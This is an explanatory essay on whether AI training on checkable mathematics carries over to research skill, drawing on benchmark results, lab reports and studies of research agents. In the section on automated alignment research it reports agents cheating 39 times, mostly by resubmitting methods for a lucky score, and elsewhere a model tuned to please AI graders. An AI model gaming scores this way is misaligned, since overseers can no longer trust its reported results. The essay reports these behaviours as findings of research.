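The manuscripts vary the most. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error undermined one argument and the two papers that relied on it, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. About a third of the results had formal proofs when they appeared, and the share has since grown. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but with some serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Specialists are still struggling to understand some of the important ones. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his work, but he wasn't sure that anyone understood it, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026)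 reports.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. The 722 manuscripts cover 372 problems, so if the model failed on at least two thousand, it made progress on fewer than one in six of the problems it tried. That would still be extraordinary for open research problems, but readers who see only the successes will overestimate how often the model succeeds.

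The manuscripts are also less varied than their list of fields suggests. Some concern computer science, including one on the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about which problems have no efficient approximate solution. But these are theorems with proofs, like the rest. Success on them is evidence of breadth within mathematics, but it gives little evidence that the model could maintain a large program.

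### Strong at mathematics, uneven elsewhere

If skill at mathematics carried over strongly, the model that is best at mathematics should also lead in most other fields. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test because it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and no other model can score much higher.

Astra trailed on other tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many subjects, OpenAI's launch table gave Astra 57.2% with tools and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 65.0%. Astra also trailed Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Anthropic's report on that model. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and Opus 5.5 came out almost three weeks after Astra. The Humanity's Last Exam result is more persuasive because OpenAI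 reported its own model's lower score.

GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version from November 2026, had a similarly uneven reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes it as able to solve extremely hard problems while often failing to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one writer's summary of mostly negative feedback from users, not a measurement. But contest problems are precisely worded, so they give a model no practice at working out what somebody wants.

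Overall scores hide much of this variation. Mowshowitz notes that the leading models tied at 62 on the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ran at its second most expensive setting. The index no longer includes a test of mathematics alone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as legacy tests, along with LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. So four of the five tests that supply most of the evidence about open models no longer count towards this ranking of commercial models.

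Low scores on newer tests are also easy to misread. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores only 12% on its test, which covers eleven fields including law, biology and chip design. The gap between that score and 97.6% on FrontierMath may reflect only the difficulty of the tests, not a failure of transfer, because GDPx was built to be hard for the best models. It would be more useful to know whether a model that gains a lot in mathematics over its predecessor also gains on GDPx.

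OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on GDPval, the company's test of professional work, with tasks grouped by department. GPT-5.6 did better overall, but the size of the improvement varied by kind of work. Results also varied within OpenAI's own research, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*.

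### Why scores rise together

Scores in different fields rise together across several years of models. For example, according to Mint's history of OpenAI's progress, the company's best model scored 23% on a contest mathematics test in mid-2023, and its successor reached 95% by the end of 2024. A few months later, OpenAI's models passed the peak competitive-programming rating of Mark Chen, the company's research chief and a former contest champion.

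This pattern is much weaker evidence for transfer than it looks, because almost everything about the models improved over the same period. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores have a correlation of 0.90 across many models (1 would mean that they rise in perfect step), and that each has a correlation of 0.95 with the model's release date. The correlation that remains after accounting for the date is

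$$\frac{0.90 - 0.95 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx -0.03$$

Almost nothing is left. These figures are invented, but any comparison that mixes old and new models has the same problem. It makes more sense to compare models of similar age and overall ability, and ask whether those unusually good at mathematics are also unusually good at other things.

In a 2025 analysis titled *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the patterns that best summarized models' scores on many tests. The largest by far was general capability, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The next pattern set apart models that were good at working as agents but relatively weak at mathematics and vision. He called it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which fitted it best.

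A common cause would produce the general pattern, although strong transfer could too. The second pattern is harder to explain by strong transfer from mathematics to agent work, because the two skills diverge there. But a company that devotes more of its limited training budget to agents has less left for mathematics, and that trade-off could hide a real benefit of mathematics training for agent work.

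The pattern may also be fading. By late 2026, Anthropic had both the strongest reputation for agents and one of the most impressive results in mathematics, the Riemann proof that Alpöge produced with Claude, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Skill at long coding tasks may have carried over to proofs, the reverse of what Bubeck describes. It is equally possible that Anthropic added much more mathematics to its training.

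### What undisclosed training hides

OpenAI hasn't published what the model behind the Navier–Stokes result trained on, and neither it nor Anthropic publishes how much of its reinforcement learning is on mathematics, code or other subjects. Outsiders can't calculate the share of the gain recovered, because they have only the finished model's score.

Outsiders can't rule out direct training in the other fields either. When a new model improves at both mathematics and law, the company may have hired lawyers to write training tasks. Even a report that a model had "no training" in some field would need to specify the kind of training, because every large model is trained on text about subjects such as law and biology before reinforcement learning begins.

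It is also hard to know whether a model had already seen the ideas behind a result. Buckmaster had kept drafts of his work on related fluid equations in Codex. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI said in its announcement that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had shown that his prompts could not have influenced the system, including through training, but no outsider has the data to confirm this.

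The secrecy also weakens the sceptics' case. Astra might have scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam without its mathematics training, so its second place doesn't show that the training failed to transfer. Anthropic may have trained on more science questions, given its model better search tools or built a larger model.

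## Do models that excel at mathematics do research well?

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models produced the best-known proofs of 2026, also use their models for AI research, and both have published figures on how much of it the models can handle. Outside researchers have given agents whole projects and had specialists grade the work. The agents write code and run experiments very well, and they can improve a score that someone else has chosen, sometimes faster than people can. They are much worse at designing a convincing study and interpreting its results.

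These abilities need separate evidence, because a computer can check only some of them. The table breaks a research project into parts, using the example of a study that tests whether mathematics training improves coding.

| Part of the work | In the example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding that the effect on coding is worth months of work | Nothing automatic, and people may take years to agree |
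| Designing the comparison | Adding a copy trained on code, and picking the tests | Specialists |
| Implementing | Writing the training and scoring programs | Software tests, which miss some errors |
| Running | Restarting failed runs and collecting the results | A program, almost completely |
| Improving a score | Adjusting the training until the coding score stops rising | The score, on problems kept out of training |
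| Interpreting | Asking whether answer format explains the gain | Specialists, or another experiment |
| Judging importance | Deciding whether three points should change anyone's plans | Other researchers, eventually |

Computer-checked mathematics is an unusual kind of research because Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In most other fields, an experiment can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

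Epoch AI has made a much more detailed list for AI companies, with over sixty tasks in six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Epoch rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. OpenAI sorted its agents' work into these categories, and Anthropic rated its own research on the same scale.

### Writing the code and running the experiments

The most demanding outside test is in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question concerned the personas that language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles its training data.

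An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, including a one-day extension. It had $3,000 for its own model use, further credit for graphics cards, its own computer and web access. The answers were unpublished, so it couldn't have memorized them or looked them up. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

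The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent on the tables project found the cause and fixed it. The researchers stepped in only for practical matters, such as login details and a bug in the software around the model, and to request a clearer rewrite at the end. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

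CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code, the company's coding tool, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months before. In one of these tasks, an upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computers, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours.

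Another Claude model decided which of those sessions had succeeded, so the 76% depends partly on how well one Claude model recognizes another's mistakes. The CORE-Bench result doesn't have this weakness, but reproducing a known result is an easier task because the original researchers have already decided what to do.

### Improving a score

In tests that Anthropic and its collaborators have run, agents can already beat people at improving a fixed score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

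In a more open-ended project, Anthropic studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model working alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. If those two scored 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would have closed half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97%.

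The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the way to score it. The agents also had 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing, while the human researchers had perhaps 80 hours in total if they worked ordinary weeks. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behavior, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's false belief. The team includes Anthropic staff. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one behavior at a time, for up to 48 hours, trying to improve scores on several public tests of that behavior. They proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the results.

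For each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{starting score}}{1 - \text{starting score}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents' target was the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test fails to improve, so the agents couldn't succeed by specializing in one test. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

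For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. When agents had only one test to improve, the result did not carry over to other tests, similar to how narrow RL training can harm other skills.

Chen's group also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the behaviors, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them based on the scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good a method is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had a random error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. Chen's group therefore doesn't treat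 this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

The researchers also started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets scored about the same, which suggests that the agents didn't need a person to suggest a good method. But every run began with a survey of published methods, and the agents mostly worked from those. For the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the agents' proposals used one technique based on an earlier paper. The agents were very good at finding which known approach worked best and tuning it, and the experiment gave them little reason to try anything more original.

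When scoring is noisy, resubmitting the same method can earn a better score by chance, whereas resubmitting the same proof to Lean gains nothing. The researchers caught 39 cases of cheating among the 1,601 methods that agents submitted. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score.

The team's last experiment was closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and raised its alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet's data contained only about 2,400 examples, but those examples targeted the same ten behaviors that the score measured, while Anthropic's training had to cover many others.

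### Designing a study and reading its results

Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote two papers, and both were clear rejections. On a scale of 1 to 6, the researchers who wrote the original studies gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1. Most of their complaints were about parts of the work that no program could have checked.

| Complaint | Project | Part of the research |
|---|---|---|
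| Chose the personality traits by hand, with no principle behind the choice | Personas | Designing the comparison |
| Used a measure that may be circular | Personas | Designing the comparison |
| Gave little reason for the small size and coverage of its training data | Personas | Designing the comparison |
| Concluded that no useful signal exists after a few had failed | Tables | Interpreting |
| Added little to published work | Tables | Judging importance |
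| Buried the findings in dense, heavily qualified prose | Both | Communicating |

The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But each agent tested its ideas on small, hand-made or artificial data and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent on the tables project rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had tried to build couldn't exist.

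A failed test on a small dataset is weak evidence that an idea is wrong. Suppose an idea has a real effect of half a standard deviation, and the researcher takes ten measurements with it and ten without. A standard significance test would detect the effect only about 19% of the time. If six ideas all had real effects of that size, there would be a 29% chance that all six tests failed. An experienced researcher would usually run a larger test before giving up on an idea, and the agents had the budget to do so, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

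A separate copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked traits. The agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications, but neither started again with a better design. Kirgis and colleagues may have encouraged this by requiring a paper at the end, with no option to report failure.

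Some of the work had value. In the personas project, the agent trained a model on the tone of harmful advice and found that this didn't make the model behave harmfully more widely, a result that interested the original authors. The agents also didn't invent results to make the papers more appealing, and they usually gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex software, to see whether the failures were specific to one model. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the earlier work by finding a real dataset to use. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little to test the best one properly, and it also made no new contribution.

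Two projects are a very small sample. The graders, who are also co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions their own way. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Even so, readers can see without trusting the scores that six quick, failed attempts to build a detector don't rule one out. It is less certain that the newest models would make the same mistakes. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted it from advanced AI research, and both companies have released stronger models since.

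The agents received their questions from the original authors, so the study doesn't test whether a model can choose a question worth studying. It does suggest that a good question and a good list of first ideas aren't enough to do research well.

### Judging a next step or a finished paper

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement separately. It picked 129 moments from records of its researchers working with Claude, each one a point where the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

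Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, the 13-point rise is about twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller. The test included only moments where the researcher had chosen badly, so, as the company acknowledges, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The judge may also have favoured suggestions that sounded like its own.

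Choosing the next step in an investigation is a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, and that people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at much the same things.

Reviewing papers also tests judgement, but the evidence is ambiguous. The AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was right to reject the two drafts, but both were bad, and without good papers in the test, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The AI reviewer also gave serious faults about as much prominence as minor ones, and mostly rated the drafts "weak reject" when the experts thought them much worse. One of the outside AI review tools recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents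 gave that opinion too much weight.

Human reviewers aren't a very reliable standard either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. A model trained to win one committee's approval would learn partly from chance, whereas a contest problem has the same answer every time.

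Poor judgement does more harm when nobody notices it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI reviewers spot. The graders found the errors in the personas and tables papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Most research isn't read by people who know the questions that well, and the agents' papers had the data, code and references that usually make a paper look sound.

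### How much research the laboratories hand over

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. So the claim is mostly about carrying out research, and it agrees with what outside tests have found.

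Even there, the agents need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failures, so the share of all such tasks that agents finished alone was lower still. If agents had succeeded at 70% of them and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would have finished under a third unaided. But an intervention might be a single short correction, and people supervising a junior colleague also make corrections.

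OpenAI also found that very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning. This is weak evidence that agents can't plan, because a plan that sets a team's work for months may fit on one page, while the code for it runs to thousands of lines. The finding does show that researchers weren't yet delegating much planning to agents.

Anthropic's figures focus more on independence. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch's scale, on which AI at level 3 does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, where AI works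 without a person involved.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. If many tasks were already just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would raise them all to it. Anthropic also noted that its own models produced the ratings. A task can count as led by Claude whether or not its result was valuable, so the index measures who does the work more than how good the research is.

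Measures of researchers' output have similar problems. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, used economic models to estimate how much more work the extra code represents, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with the analysis.

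Surveys are even weaker evidence. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized the survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

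### The part played by mathematics training

None of these studies compares a model before and after mathematics training. All the agents ran on finished commercial models whose training mix is secret, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether mathematics training caused the agents' successes or failures.

The closest thing to a comparison is between two reasoning settings of the same model. Before their main runs, Kirgis and colleagues tried both projects with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off. The agents skimmed the literature, wrote papers that were almost impossible to follow and finished within a few days. The researchers thought the results were too poor to send to the original authors. With reasoning set very high, the literature reviews and the writing improved, but the agents still gave up on ideas too early.

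RLVR teaches models to reason at length, so this is a hint that something it strengthens is useful in research. But the setting controls how much a trained model reasons, whatever it was trained on, so switching reasoning off would also have removed any reasoning learned from code. The researchers also revised the instructions and software around the model between the two sets of runs, which could account for part of the improvement.

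Developers could also train models directly on machine-learning engineering, because much of it can be scored automatically. MLE-bench, for instance, contains 75 contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to improve a small language model, then tests that model on questions with known answers. Either kind of score could serve as a reward in RLVR, as software tests do.

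Published results on these benchmarks mostly come from testing finished agents, so they don't show what such training would add. One exception is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the system keeps versions that score well on SWE-bench and another programming test. However, it includes no agent trained on mathematics for comparison.

Surge AI's experiment with Kimi is the closest evidence of what direct training could do. Kimi learned to finish its work more carefully, which would also help an agent run experiments. This habit might even have led Kirgis and colleagues' agents to test an idea properly before dropping it, but none of the benchmarks in Surge AI's experiment requires a model to decide whether a negative result is convincing.

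When the research task is to improve a score, researchers could use existing benchmarks to calculate what share of the gain from training directly on that task a model gets from training on mathematics instead. When the task is to choose a question or judge a result, they could only have experts grade the model's work before and after mathematics training.

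## Will progress on checkable tasks bring research ability with it?

No published study has had experts grade a model's research judgement before and after mathematics training, so people argue from indirect evidence. Optimists think reasoning is one general skill and enough practice on checkable problems will improve everything that depends on it. Supporters of the opposing view, confinement, expect models to become good at whatever developers can reward and to lag elsewhere. Some people think transfer works but needs several times more practice. Others expect researchers to turn much of their work into checkable parts, so that less transfer is needed.

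### Reasoning as a general skill

One optimistic argument, from Bubeck, is that long proofs teach a model to find and fix its own errors. Another is that, in everyday use, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could explain a scientific paper and suggest follow-up experiments far better than a model that had only learned to predict text. Follow-up experiments have no answer key, so optimists conclude that the skill came from practice on tasks with checkable answers.

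Sceptics accept the comparison but not the conclusion, because a commercial model has also imitated good answers and learned from people's preferences, and it may have practised explaining papers. A fairer comparison would be with a model that had the same computing budget but trained only by imitation and on preferences. Optimists reply that nobody could afford to build such a model, because people would have to write or select an enormous number of scientific solutions, while a model in RLVR writes its own. That is a good reason to prefer RLVR, but it doesn't show that skill spreads from one kind of task to another.

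Progress on checkable tasks seems most likely to help with research by improving working habits. Practice on these tasks may teach a model to back out of a dead end, keep notes that won't confuse it later, and read the documentation before writing code, all of which a research agent needs. The same practice also teaches narrow tricks, such as where to put a function in a file, which are useless elsewhere. If models learn the general habits early and the narrow tricks later, transfer should be large at first and then fade.

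The conversation experiments by Yin and colleagues fit that pattern. With 1,000 conversation prompts, their raw 4-billion-parameter model improved from 58.5% to 83.5% on HumanEval, and it did not improve further with 5,000 (82.3%). On MATH500, it improved from 71.6% to 76.4% with 1,000 prompts and 79.2% with 5,000. But we would also expect early gains if a raw model mostly needed to learn how to answer a request.

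Optimists also point out that Claude models have become better at playing Pokémon even though Claude has never trained on the game, according to a notice on the public broadcast of its play. However, successive models improved at almost everything, and Anthropic may have trained them on other games.

### Ability where the rewards are

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues in *Verifiability* that a model improves quickly at tasks it can practise. Practice requires an environment that developers can reset, that allows many attempts to be made efficiently, and that scores each one automatically. He argues that ability at any other task has to come from weaker methods such as imitation, or from the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

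Jason Wei, who co-wrote an influential paper on getting models to reason step by step, made a related argument in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). He starts from the observation that "some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve". A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Scientific hypotheses are the reverse, since anyone can propose one in a minute but testing it may take years.

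Wei's law is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The Chinese blogger NOTA6 (2026) lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* ("Whatever is easy to verify, AI will do"). The table applies them to a contest problem and a research plan.

| Condition | Contest mathematics | A research plan |
|---|---|---|
| An objectively right answer exists | Yes | Often not |
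| A check takes seconds | Yes | It takes months or years |
| One system can check many answers at once | Yes | Each plan needs its own study |
| The check closely tracks quality | Mostly, though a lucky guess can pass | Weakly, since a good plan can fail |
| The score has degrees | Usually not | Only if a judge gives a rating |

Contest mathematics became the standard material for RLVR even though it doesn't meet the last condition, so a task doesn't have to meet all five, but a research plan meets at most one of them.

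Wei's law is also a weaker claim than confinement. It predicts that AI will master tasks that are solvable and easy to check, but makes no prediction about other tasks. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle the dispute between optimists and supporters of confinement. Both expected rapid progress in mathematics, because a program can check a proof written in Lean.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, doubts that today's training produces general ability. In an interview published by Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". CTech reports his example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings the first back when the user complains. He blames reinforcement learning for making models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", and companies for choosing training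 tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at little else.

That interview came out on November 25, 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Sutskever also predicted that making models another hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they can do.

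A model can generalize much worse than a person and still become useful at research, because it gets far more practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during its training, more than any student ever will. Sutskever's comparison is about how much a learner gets from each hour of practice, so it doesn't show that a model improves only on the tasks it practised.

According to a write-up of a later interview on xskill, Karpathy now thinks a model's uneven abilities depend on how much attention developers give a task in training as well as on whether they can check it. This is sensible, but it makes confinement harder to test. If a model is poor at reading conflicting evidence, the cause could be that the task is hard to check or that the developer gave it little attention.

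### A price for transfer

If transfer works but is inefficient, its price is a ratio:

$$k = \frac{\text{practice on mathematics needed to reach a given score}}{\text{practice on the task itself needed to reach that score}}$$

In an informal online exchange, one participant guessed that the ratio k usually lies between 3 and 10 for neighbouring tasks, such as solving olympiad problems and judging which of two proofs is clearer. He added that diminishing returns would keep k from being constant. A sceptic in the same exchange guessed that tasks without a check get less than 10% of the proportional improvement that checkable tasks get. Both guesses could be right, because the sceptic's figure would also be low if direct training on the unchecked task achieved little.

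Even a constant ratio of 10 would undermine the idea that progress stays confined to checkable tasks. Suppose a mathematics problem costs $1 to obtain and check, and a legal task with an expert's marking scheme costs $100. At a ratio of 10, ten mathematics problems would teach as much legal skill as one legal task, so developers could get that skill for $10 instead of $100.

Yin and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the ratio for open-ended conversation. They used two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another model compares each reply with a reference model's reply. The score is the percentage of these comparisons that the tested model wins.

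| Starting model and test | Before | After mathematics | After conversation | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 45.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 | 59% |

Training on mathematics, which contains no conversation, produces about half of the gain from training on conversation, or somewhat more. Some of this improvement probably comes from the raw models learning to answer requests properly. When the researchers used a different judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the scores were lower but the conversation-trained model kept its lead.

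The smaller model reached 34.8 on AlpacaEval after 1,000 conversation prompts and 29.9 after 5,000 mathematics problems. On this test, the ratio is therefore at least five, which is within the range of the guess. It's at least four if we count training steps, because the conversation run took a quarter as many steps as the mathematics run.

But the ratio doesn't stay constant. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same raw model on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Even if it took ten checkable questions to match one conversation prompt, that training should have matched 23,000 conversation prompts, and 5,000 were enough to reach 61.2. The two teams trained their models differently, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that training on checkable questions improves conversation up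 to a certain level, after which more adds little.

A judge's rating of a single reply is also a poor measure of research ability. The ceiling might be higher for deriving a consequence from a theory, which is more like mathematics, and lower for choosing which question to study.

### Breaking research into checkable parts

The decomposition view doesn't depend on transfer. NOTA6 recounts Wei's point that people can make a task checkable by preparing for it. Contest mathematics is easy to check only because someone wrote down the answers beforehand, and programming only after someone has written tests. Researchers could prepare parts of their own work in the same way.

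In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Kim takes this further and suggests that an agent could create its own checks for subproblems as it works. For example, an agent studying whether mathematics training improves coding could count the answers that the scoring program failed to read, repeat the training from a different random start, and confirm that no test problem appears in the training data. These small, checkable tasks cover much of what a careful reviewer would ask for.

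This view is compatible with confinement. Someone who believes that models learn only what developers reward can still expect rapid progress in research, if enough of research can be rewarded.

Somebody still has to choose the parts, however. Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran their experiments correctly but concluded too much from them. An agent can also overlook the same things in its checks as in its work. The untrained Kimi model, for example, tested only the cases its code already handled.

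A few wrong judgements can make a study fail. Suppose a study has 20 steps that a program can check and three that need judgement. If the checks make all 20 steps correct and the model gets each judgement right 60% of the time, the study succeeds in about 22% of attempts (0.6³). More practice on the 20 steps wouldn't improve that figure. Trying every option at each of the three decisions would help only if the model could recognize the right result at the end.

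### Rewards without an answer key

Developers put a good deal of effort into rewards for open-ended work. They could put in little if reinforcement learning on mathematics also produced every other skill.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained models to reason at length before replying, as in RLVR, but used a learned reward model to score the replies. They trained on about 7,500 real user requests. These models beat otherwise identical ones that replied without reasoning by 3 to 8 points on chat tests. Long reasoning therefore helps outside mathematics when developers train for it there.

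Bhaskar and colleagues also report that their models beat mathematics-trained ones by 10 to 25 points on an average of four chat and writing tests. The models had different starting points, and some of the gaps in the published scores are smaller than that, but one pair is fairly closely matched. SimpleRL's 7-billion-parameter model and one of theirs both started from raw Qwen2.5. The raw model averaged about −5 (one of the tests has a scale that goes down to −100), the mathematics-trained model 25.5 and theirs 35.3. Training on mathematics therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain that their training did.

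In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, trained models with a judge that used a separate rubric for each question. In relative terms, their best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond than models trained with a judge that gave each answer one overall rating.

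Developers can also rewrite an open task as a multiple-choice question. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes doing this at the Chinese company Baidu with about 20,000 requests. Each request came with two replies, one marked as better in an existing dataset. The model had to pick that reply, and a simple program checked its choice. Training on these questions alone made the model's own replies very short, so the researchers added a small number of ordinary requests and had a reward model score the replies.

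The method raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's average on seven open-ended tests to 40.8, compared with 37.5 for training with a reward model alone. Nearly half of the 3.3-point lead came from AlpacaEval. The lead was 2.3 points for a smaller reasoning model and only 0.5 for a model that had not learned to reason at length. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method requires strong reasoning to begin with, though three models are too few to establish this. If they are right, practice on mathematics could make later training on open tasks more productive, an indirect form of transfer.

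| Reward for open-ended work | Gain over math-only RL | Gain over other training on open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model on conversation (Yin and colleagues, 4B model) | 31 points on AlpacaEval, 15 on Arena-Hard | 59 points on AlpacaEval, 67 on Arena-Hard, compared with imitating chat replies |
| Reward model after long reasoning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | About 10 points in the closest match | 3 to 8 points on chat |
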